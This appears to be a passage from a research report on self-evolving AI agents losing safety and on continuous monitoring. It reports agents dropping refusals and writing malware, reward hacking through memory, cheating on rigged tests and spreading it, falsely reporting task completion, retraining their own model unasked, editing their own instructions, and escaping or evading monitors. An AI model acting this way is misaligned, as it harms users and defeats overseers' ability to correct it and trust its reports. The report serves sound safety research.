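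SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practicing on tasks of increasing difficulty, lost some of its refusals in the same way. Before training, it declined to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten people on social media, but afterward it opened the editing software and began the task. It completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 tasks that involved a dangerous request or environment, up from 39.5% before training. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks with phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with CAPTCHAs, though each of these groups contained only a handful of tasks.

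All but one of the retrained models were small. The exception, a 70-billion-parameter model that practiced on planning tasks, also became less safe. The Absolute-Zero models had weak safeguards from the start and gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests before retraining. These results don't show how much safety a large commercial model would lose, especially if its developer mixed safety examples into the training.

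### Accumulating memories

The largest fall in refusals occurred in an agent whose weights never changed. SE-Agent is a coding agent that draws strategies from its past attempts and reads them before starting new work. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, and let it learn for three rounds from real bugs in open-source software. Its success rate on a set of 50 such bugs rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave the agent the 160 requests for malicious software. Without its saved strategies, it refused 99.4% of them and carried out 0.6%. With the strategies, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

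Surprisingly, the memories affected how the agent responded to requests for malware, even though they came from ordinary bug fixing. Part of the reason may be how the researchers presented them. At first, the agent's instructions were one line calling it a helpful coding assistant. The later instructions contained the memories and repeated encouragement to use past successes to complete the task. Shao and colleagues did not test the same encouragement with equally long but irrelevant text, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from what the agent had learned.

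Their other main memory test covers reward hacking, in which an agent pursues a high score instead of the goal the score is meant to measure. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory held three past successes, three past failures, and figures for how often each possible action had pleased the user. This history always favored a bad shortcut. In one case, refunds had earned high ratings, and the agent issued a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. In another, reassurance had earned better ratings than sending people to the hospital, and an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

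Seven models took the unsafe shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. In a run with published counts for each model, failures ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judges agreed with almost all of the automatic verdicts. Models gave unsafe answers in 63 of 70 customer service cases, but in only 22 finance cases. Shao and colleagues think safety training does more to keep a model from taking the shortcut when the stakes are obvious. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 told the gunshot patient to call emergency services, reasoning that the poor ratings for such advice must have come from people with less serious medical problems.

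Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested 11 newer models on 40 cases of the same design (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). Ten of the models gave unsafe answers in at most one of the ten customer-service cases without a memory, but in at least nine once they had one. Averaged over all models and fields, the share of unsafe answers rose from 12.5% to 66.4%. The same ten models already behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of the sales cases without a memory, so memory doesn't explain all of the unsafe behavior. Several people worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication.

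Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that failed none of the 40 cases, although its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had failed 23 in the earlier study. Developers can apparently remove this weakness, at least for cases like these. But it doesn't disappear simply because models improve, since GPT-5.2 failed 25 cases and the older GPT-5 had failed 14. None of these models is still current.

The researchers wrote the histories to make the wrong action look successful, so the percentages measure how well a model resists a bad lesson, not how often a model would learn one in real work. One longer simulation came closer to measuring that by letting the agent form its memory as it worked. A customer-service agent handled 100 requests from a simulated customer, received a rating after each, and answered 10 test questions after every 10 requests. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly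 before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

A single event can therefore have as much effect as a long decline. But this evidence comes from one simulation with very few test questions, and the raters in such simulations may push the agent toward bad behavior. In the rating instructions that Shao and colleagues publish, a simulated customer buying a drone is told to give a high score only if the seller lies, so an agent that becomes dishonest with that customer has learned what the customer rewards.

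### Saving tools and rearranging the work

Shao and colleagues tested tool creation with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as a program that unpacks an archive file into a folder. The second was similar but risky. In the archive example, the risk was that the archive might contain a file designed to overwrite something elsewhere on the computer. Eight models produced an unsafe result on the second task 65.5% of the time on average. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the saved tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound one. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, which left in the ages and postal codes that could identify a patient.

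The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. Even the most careful of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. However, the agents had instructions to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only for reference, which made the hidden code easy to miss. Liu and colleagues found similar results in their 11 newer models, which reused a tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of the paired tasks and failed to reject 82% to 95% of the malicious projects.

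Liu and colleagues report that both rates were zero before the agents began to evolve. They were zero by definition, since an agent that has saved no tools and fetched no outside code cannot misuse either. Neither study measured how often the same models write vulnerable code when they start from nothing. The results therefore show that agents keep and reuse flawed tools, but not that learning made the agents less careful.

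The workflow test does have a baseline, a single step in which a Qwen model with 72 billion weights wrote an answer. AFlow, a method that searches for better arrangements of an agent's steps, started from that step. After 20 rounds of search, it had produced a workflow that wrote three answers separately and selected one. Accuracy on a set of programming exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. The refusal rate for malicious software requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

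No step in the new workflow looks dangerous, but Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to choose the most complete answer, so it picked working malicious code over a harmless imitation. If each of the three attempts independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step never chose a refusal when it had an alternative, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did. That would happen 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, but the calculation suggests that the workflow could refuse this rarely even if the model's own inclination to refuse had not changed.

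Shao and colleagues also gave the same Qwen model a memory and concluded that rearranging the workflow did more harm, but their figures are mixed. Attack success rose by 28.7 points with the new workflow and 21.9 with the memory, while refusals fell by 30.7 points with the new workflow and 34.4 with the memory.

### Does the damage grow with time?

A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether an agent keeps getting worse. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents' memory over time, using 108 cases of everyday advice and 83 tasks that require tools. Each case runs for three rounds. The agent starts with both sound and misleading memories, such as a note that coffee relieved someone's headache, and each answer it gives is added to its memory. In half the runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticizes caution.

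The study tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Averaged across models, the share of unsafe responses rose from about 76% in the first round to 80% in the third without the biased user, and from about 75% to 88% with that user.

The rise in the unsafe share between rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because each round uses different questions and the later ones seem harder. On the tool tasks, one Qwen model without memory went from 78.3% unsafe to 89.2%, almost exactly as it did with memory. Comparing runs on the same questions avoids this problem, and in the third round that comparison shows the biased user adding about 8 percentage points to the unsafe share.

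On the advice questions, most of the harm from memory appeared in the first round. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27.3% of the first-round questions without memory and to 67.0% with it, and the gap was no wider by the third round, as one would expect when the misleading notes are there from the start. *MemEvoBench* is therefore better evidence about bad memories and bad feedback than about slow decline in safety. The best evidence of slow decline is still the Absolute-Zero training run, where the test questions stayed the same throughout.

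### What simple fixes recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple fixes for most of these problems. They trained the Absolute-Zero model further on 1,000 examples that favored safe answers. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references and decide independently. They told agents that were packaging outside code to refuse if the project was unsafe, and they told AFlow's selection step to avoid harmful answers. Higher figures in the table indicate greater safety.

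| What the agent changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion) | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (40 cases in four fields, average) | Safe actions | 100% | 28.2% | 48.6% |
| Outside code (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Not measured | 7.3% | 69.0% |
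| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every fix helped, but none fully restored safety to its starting level in the cases where that level was known. Extra training recovered nearly three-quarters of the safety lost through changes to the weights. The warning about memories recovered a little over a quarter of SE-Agent's lost refusals, without reducing the number of bugs it could fix. Shao and colleagues also propose scanning each new tool before the agent saves it and again whenever the agent reuses it, but they did not test this.

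The warnings helped some models far more than others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a reminder that outside code may be dangerous cut the acceptance of malicious projects from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS still accepted 89%. The models that improved this much could evidently already recognize malicious code but were not checking for it. The warning about memories helped less, lowering the average share of unsafe answers from 66.4% to 53.2%. It eliminated GPT-5.2's failures in sales, but in customer service every answer remained unsafe.

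Xie and colleagues had more success when they gave the agent a tool for correcting misleading entries in its memory and, for the advice questions, a web search to check them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of unsafe advice in the first round fell from 67% to 19%. With the biased user it rose to 30% by the third round, so the agent was not correcting bad lessons as fast as it picked them up.

### Habits that pass from one agent to another

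An agent can also pick up a fault from other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. The instructions forbade workarounds and told the agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could therefore pass the test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

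When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling agents that the record would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases with this sentence and in 4 of 68 without it. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

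Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they arrived early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% if the record had already labeled it as accepted.

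Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents' weights were fixed, so testing each agent alone would have missed nearly all of the cheating.

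It is less clear that the habit lasts. Agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Many real agents use written notes to carry lessons forward, but here the notes passed on little of the habit.

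Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Agents that change themselves in more realistic settings

There is less evidence from outside such controlled tasks. Only one report describes the OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add to its own instructions, but Liu and colleagues have since observed similar behavior directly. They let OpenClaw agents read and post for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and recorded whether the agents edited the file that holds their core instructions. Agents on the weakest models mostly read the posts and left the file alone. Agents on more capable models edited it on their own initiative,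 and those on MiniMax-M2.1 did so most actively. Agents whose starting instructions put security first were much less likely to edit the file.

In this case, the changes appear to have made the agents safer. The researchers gave a file that a MiniMax agent had rewritten to agents on four models, then tried 30 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages to hijack agents that read them. The attacks' success rate fell on all four models, from 53.3% to 33.3% on the weakest and from 3.3% to zero on MiniMax itself. This is probably because of what the agents had been reading, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety awareness. Reading a forum with different content might have made them less safe. The test also used only one rewritten file, and the improvement on MiniMax was a difference of one attack out of 30.

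In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using and attacking a group of autonomous agents. Its eleven case studies include agents passing unsafe practices to one another and agents falsely reporting that they had finished tasks. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes one of these cases. A researcher insisted that an agent called Ash delete an email, but Ash had no tool for doing so. Ash reset its own email program and reported that the problem was solved, although the email was still on the mail provider's server. This was a serious error of judgment, but there is no sign that Ash had learned it, and it might have done the same on its first day.

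The AI security company Irregular found a more direct route to misevolution in controlled experiments published in September 2026. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, it describes a coding agent that was given a routine maintenance task on an application. The agent retrained the model behind the application and put the new version into service, though nobody had told it to train anything or replace the model. Future copies of the agent ran on that same model. Irregular also showed that this kind of training can remove a model's learned refusals.

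An agent can retrain itself only if it has access to its weights, the tools to train them and a way to put the result into use, so most users of commercial agents do not face this risk. But an operator who runs an openly available model may assume that its weights are fixed when the agent can change them. If the agent did change them, a safety case that depends on fixed weights would fail even though no one had decided to retrain the model.

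### More dangerous, or only more willing?

Nearly all of these results concern propensity. SE-Agent carried out more requests for malicious software after learning from bug fixing, but its underlying model had not changed, and it could probably have written much of that software from the start if it had not refused. An attack success rate combines willingness with skill, so a rise could come from either or both.

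The agents got better at harmless work. One Absolute-Zero model with 7 billion parameters solved 17.5% of the problems in a coding test before the learning and 25.3% after. SEAgent's success rate on tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. These skills could carry over to hacking, but none of these studies tested hacking, or any other ability that developers treat as a severe risk, before and after the learning. *EvoArena* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests agents while software, command-line tasks and users' preferences change, but it measures only how accurately they do their work.

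The method OpenAI used on gpt-oss suggests how to separate new ability from greater willingness. Researchers could copy an agent before and after six months of learning, train both copies to comply with every request, and let each keep its own memory and tools. If the later copy still did better on a hacking test, the agent would have gained a dangerous ability, and if the two did equally well, it would only have become more willing. The test would also need an agent with a long history of real use, and none of these experiments comes close to providing one. The longest customer-service simulation covered 100 requests, the Moltbook agents ran for two days, and *Agents of Chaos* studied its agents for two weeks.

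## Can continuous monitoring catch new capabilities and new faults?

The longest of those experiments ran for two weeks, but a company that operates an agent can watch it for as long as people use it. Continuous monitoring means collecting evidence about an agent while it works and comparing it with the agent's earlier behavior. It is good at catching faults that happen often or leave an obvious trace. It is much worse at catching rare faults, and worst at detecting a dangerous ability that the agent has gained but not yet used.

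### What operators can watch

The most basic evidence is a complete log of the agent's commands, file edits, tool calls and messages. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says good monitoring detects mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies, and triggers automatic safeguards or human review.

A log of a learning agent's actions leaves out the changes that led to them, so operators also need a record of every addition, edit and deletion in the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. With such a record, someone could have noticed the OpenClaw agent's additions to its own instructions on the first night instead of two weeks later. Deletions also matter, as Sheth and colleagues' account of another OpenClaw agent shows. Its user had told it to ask before acting, but when its working memory filled up, its software condensed the history and dropped that instruction. The agent then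 began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

The record is more useful if it notes where each item came from and what the agent may do with it. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, gives an agent two histories containing the same claim, but the claim's source entitles the agent to act on it in only one of them. An agent that condenses its history into short memories can lose this difference. When one system labeled each memory with what its source permitted, unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of histories, and success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%.

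Nobody can read all these records, so developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Running a capable model on everything is expensive, but a cheap monitor can reduce the cost by sending it only the doubtful cases. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A simple filter flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, and sends about 10,000 actions to a language model. If the language model has the same error rates on the actions it receives, it sends about 108 to people, of which eight are harmful and 100 are false alarms. The other two harmful actions never reach a person, and each further stage would miss a few more.

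A warning also has to lead to action in time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address system. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after two and a half hours. Agents can sometimes weaken or deceive the monitoring, so Rein wants operators to protect logs and the software that displays them as security-critical systems.

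Operators need to know how much a monitor misses. AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and then ran it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound. Those cases show how well the monitor catches familiar kinds of cheating, but an agent that keeps learning may find an unfamiliar kind.

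Operators can also rerun a fixed set of tests on a copy of each version of the agent, so that the working agent does not remember the questions. Chen and colleagues propose keeping the tests and the agent's permissions the same while it learns from ordinary work. The tests would show whether it starts to refuse less often, skip confirmations, use tools it should not use or reveal more private information. They should include some impossible tasks, to check whether the agent gives up when it should. The operator would also record how often it gives up on tasks it could have done, because an agent that gave up on everything would otherwise look safe.

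### Tracing one stored lesson

Chen and colleagues propose describing each change in a common format, SAVER, named for its five parts: substrate, adaptation, violation, exposure and response. The table applies it to the hypothetical coding agent introduced earlier, which had learned that six commands would run its project's tests.

| Part | What it records | The coding agent's lesson |
|---|---|---|
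| Substrate | Where the lesson is stored | A script in the tool folder, and later a routine that runs the script |
| Adaptation | What the agent did to it | Added the script, modified it to reach a shared server, then built it into the routine |
| Violation | Which safety property failed | The lesson spread beyond the database where it was learned, with a password and without approval |
| Exposure | Where the failure became visible | The first unapproved change to the shared server |
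| Response | What can contain or repair it | Block the change, replace the password, and withdraw both the script and the routine |

In this scheme, an agent can adapt in seven ways. It can add, summarize, modify or forget an item, or copy it to other agents. It can also activate a stored item, which means letting it influence a current decision, or migrate it to a place where it has more authority. The coding agent's script migrated when it became part of a routine for changing live servers.

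The violation and the exposure can be weeks apart. The password entered the script in the third week, but a monitor that watched only for harmful changes to the server would have detected nothing until the fourth. The survey describes a similar gap in SkillMisevo-Bench, a test of agents that write their own skills. All 21 agent setups wrote unsafe skills. In 19 of them, the agent later retrieved such a skill, and in 15 the harm persisted in a fresh session. A test that looked only for harm in a fresh session would have missed the unsafe skills in the six setups where it did not persist.

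Tracing the lesson also helps operators repair the right part. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which poisoned entries in a shared memory looked like a fault in the model. An operator misled by this might retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place. Blocking one bad action has a similar weakness, because the coding agent would still have the routine and could try the action again the next day. Deleting the original source may not be enough either. In one example the survey describes, 80% of the attacks carried by skills still worked after researchers deleted the poisoned records from which the agent had learned those skills.

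SAVER organizes evidence, but nobody has yet shown that operators who use it catch more faults. According to the paper, ordinary access controls and records of origin can be enough when an unsafe influence stays in one place. The paper also concedes that summaries can partly erase the link between a lesson and its source. For example, if an agent condenses 50 notes into one rule, operators may be unable to tell which note caused a bad decision, even with a complete log of the agent's edits.

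### How many tests does it take?

Suppose an agent refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests, and its operator wants to detect a drop to 85% in a later version. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and requires an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it occurs. Meeting that standard takes about 140 requests per version, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

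The number of requests needed depends heavily on the size of the fall. About 20 per version would be enough to detect a collapse as large as SE-Agent's, from 99.4% refusals to 54.4%. Detecting the drop in the Absolute-Zero model's safe answers, from 64.0% to 59.5%, would take about 1,800. The requests also have to be reasonably independent, because 140 rewordings of ten ideas may provide little more information than ten requests.

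Giving both versions the same requests can make the comparison more sensitive, because random differences between requests no longer obscure the result. Suppose the earlier version refuses 133 of 140 requests and the later one refuses 119, because 16 answers switched from refusal to compliance and 2 switched the other way. If the learning had no effect, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would occur only about 0.13% of the time.

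Detecting rare faults takes far more tests. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 2,995, so an operator needs about 3,000 trials without a fault to say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. If one fault appears, the operator needs about 4,700 trials in total. An agent with a true fault rate of only 1 in 10,000 would still fail the 3,000-trial test about 26% of the time by producing at least one fault.

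A product that changes as often as Composer, with a new version about every five hours, would need more than 14,000 such trials a day. Even a successful result might not be reassuring, because an agent that takes a million actions a day with a fault rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still produce almost 1,000 faults a day. The trials also have to resemble real work, since 3,000 easy requests provide little evidence about a fault that appears only on shared servers.

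Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 checks is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. An operator who checks daily would probably have a false alarm within a month and might start to ignore the alarms. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of checks, which allows each of the 30 checks a false alarm rate of 0.17%. This raises the number of requests per version from 140 to about 280, and the operator has to decide the number of checks in advance.

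Sequential tests avoid this because an operator can look at the result after every request and stop at any time. One of them, based on work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, keeps a running score. Suppose the operator knows that the agent normally refuses 95% of requests and is worried about a fall to 85%. The score starts at 1. After *r* refusals and *c* compliances, it is

S = (0.85/0.95)ʳ × (0.15/0.05)ᶜ

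Each refusal multiplies the score by about 0.895, because the worse agent refuses slightly less often, and each compliance multiplies it by 3, because the worse agent complies three times as often. If the refusal rate is still 95%, the score stays the same on average, since 0.95 × 0.895 + 0.05 × 3 = 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An alarm set at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however often the operator checks.

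Three compliances among the first five requests would raise the score to about 21.6 and trigger the alarm. If the refusal rate had been 85% from the start, the alarm would come after about 50 requests on average. But the guarantee depends on having the correct normal rate. If the agent had refused only 93% of requests from the start, the score would tend to grow even though nothing had changed.

This version of the test is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 300 normal requests, the score is typically below one-millionth. If the refusal rate then dropped to 85%, the score would take about 260 more requests to reach 20. Operators can fix this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method known as CUSUM. They then have to give up the lifetime limit on false alarms, because a score that keeps resetting will eventually cross any threshold by chance. With the threshold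 at 10,000, false alarms come on average at least 10,000 requests apart, which is about ten weeks at 140 requests a day. The alarm would detect a fall to 85% after about 120 requests.

A steady refusal rate can also hide a change. An agent might start complying with ten requests it used to refuse and start refusing ten it used to accept, and the total would stay the same. Chen and colleagues propose a measure called boundary drift, which compares an agent's decision on each test case with that of its first version. A person still has to judge whether the changes are good or bad. Chen and colleagues also advise keeping a record of each version of the grader, because a score can rise when the grader becomes more lenient.

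### Can the tests grow with the agent?

These calculations apply only to existing questions. If an agent learns to do something nobody anticipated, a fixed set of questions may never cover it.

In 2025, Lu, Hu and Clune proposed automated capability discovery, a way to generate new questions for testing a model. One language model, called the scientist, tests another. The scientist reviews the earlier tasks, proposes a new one that should reveal something different, and specifies how to score the answer. The other model attempts the task, and the result is added to the collection that the scientist reviews before proposing the next one. The method is an open-ended search for tests. It produced thousands of tasks covering dozens of areas of ability and failure, and the automatic scores mostly agreed with people's judgments.

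An operator using this method on a learning agent would also have to give each new task to a saved earlier version, to distinguish new abilities from old ones that nobody had noticed. The scientist can propose only tasks that it can generate and score, so it may miss some abilities of an agent that has become much more capable. And because the search covers anything new, most of the tasks may test harmless skills.

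Other systems search for faults directly. Chen and colleagues describe DARWIN-Guard, which looks for ways to get around a model's refusals, varies and combines the ones that work, and trains a guard model on the results. The improved guard then faces another round of attacks. BraveGuard turns newly discovered threats into computer tasks, records what agents do on them, and trains its guard on those records. Both guards improved on their benchmarks, but neither result shows that the training examples were safe to learn from.

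A guardrail can also accumulate tools, much as the agents it watches do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one such guardrail, EVOLVE, in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. When EVOLVE encounters a risky task, one agent identifies the risk and writes a small program to check for it. A second looks for similar programs in a growing library and combines them with the new one. A third audits the result for security flaws before the system can reuse it, and faulty programs go back for repair.

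EVOLVE outperformed four other defenses on all 12 combinations of three benchmarks and four language models. The researchers measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a monitor catches most unsafe cases and raises few false alarms. EVOLVE scored between 0.86 and 0.92, while one of the other defenses scored 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another.

The library seems to have contributed little to this. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that reuses and combines old programs, F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. When they replaced the step that identifies new risks with a fixed list of categories, it fell to 0.64. Fresh analysis of each case therefore helped much more than accumulated experience, at least on this benchmark. Reuse might matter more over a longer period, but the experiments used fixed collections of cases and did not test EVOLVE against an agent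 that kept learning.

The audit contributed much more than the library. With two of the models, an average of over 20% of the programs EVOLVE first wrote contained security flaws. In one group of programming tasks, auditing and repair reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2%. At that rate, a library of 500 programs would still contain about 40 faulty ones. A language model decided which programs had flaws, so it could have missed some. A guardrail that keeps learning therefore needs its own monitoring, including a record of what it has stored and a fixed set of tests.

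Rerunning tests of dangerous abilities also carries some risk. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. It resumed most testing this autumn after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering its test design (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An operator who tests every new version for such abilities would take this risk each time, which is one reason to decide in advance when a full re-evaluation is due.

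### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that it presented as support for continuous monitoring and updating. The proof establishes a much narrower result than the announcement's claim that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (an input designed to make an AI system break its rules).

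In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) starts with a policy that forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless request about the weather in front of it. A checker examines statements about these prompts and accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. By Vassilev's theorem, any such checker will be unable to verify at least one true statement.

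The argument adapts one by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which is related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits." There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a program could go through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and then output it. This program would have to contain the number *n*, but numbers take little space to write down (a million takes only 20 bits). For a large enough *n*, the whole program would be shorter than *n* bits, yet it would output a prompt that only longer programs can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for such an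 *n*.

The unverifiable statement is about a prompt's complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A guardrail can check whether a prompt is harmful without computing that length. For example, a simple text search can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", and the theorem applies to that policy too. The proof even assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts one by one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some forbidden prompt will get past every guardrail, although both Vassilev and the announcement draw that conclusion.

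A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle, although no computer could store it.

The practical case for updating guardrails is stronger than the proof. People can express a harmful request in endless ways, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. The theorem doesn't show that this will work, since it applies to an updated guardrail as much as to the old one. It also doesn't establish how many successful attacks exist or how hard they are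 to find, and it doesn't cover systems that become unsafe through their own learning.

A follow-up paper, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), concludes more carefully that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. The title of another paper, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), makes a similar claim about programs. Under such limits, some safe changes will never be certified. An operator could still stay safe by rejecting every uncertified change, but would lose some useful improvements.

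### Why monitoring gets less reliable

A monitor can go out of date, just as a pre-release test can. A filter trained on the coding agent's commands from its first week would never have seen the routine the agent used in its fourth. The filter might flag so many harmless new commands that staff started ignoring its alerts, or miss a harmful command unlike any in its training data.

Operators can look for harmful actions that the filter missed by having a better monitor check a random sample of the actions that the filter let through. But a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Even if all of 1,000 sampled actions turned out to be harmless, the real rate of harmful ones could be as high as 0.3%. In the earlier example with a million actions a day, that rate would mean almost 3,000 harmful actions among the 990,000 that the filter let through.

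A monitor can also fail because it relies on information that the agent's software has distorted. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which the software around an agent reassembled its working context and gave an attacker's text the same status as a user's request. Automatic reviewers rated some of the resulting actions as very risky but approved them anyway because the user appeared to have asked for them. A better reviewer might make the same mistake unless it had a record of where the text came from.

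More capable agents are also harder to monitor, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. AISI tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the results, gives the figures for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

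Reading the agent's reasoning helps only if the agent writes it down. In the same research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

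Some models can tell a test from real use, which weakens the tests that operators rerun. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. If an agent learns to recognize its operator's test set, its scores could stay the same while its behavior in real work gets worse. Operators can make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real sessions, and can check whether a fault is as common in tests as in logs of real use.

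An agent can also learn from a monitor's verdicts. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Either way, the developer would see fewer mentions of shortcuts and might count that as success. In the second case, though, the model's reasoning would have become less useful for monitoring.

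An agent that learns after release could pick up the same habit from its own notes, without retraining. After a monitor blocks an action, the agent might record that the action was wrong, or it might record which wording to avoid next time. Hiding every verdict from the agent would prevent both lessons, and Chen and colleagues want agents to remember refusals and corrections so that they do not learn only from their successes. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent which rule it broke and to keep a second monitor whose verdicts never enter the agent's memory or training. If the first monitor's alarms become rarer while the second's do not, the agent may be learning to avoid detection.

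## What growth in capability should trigger a new evaluation?

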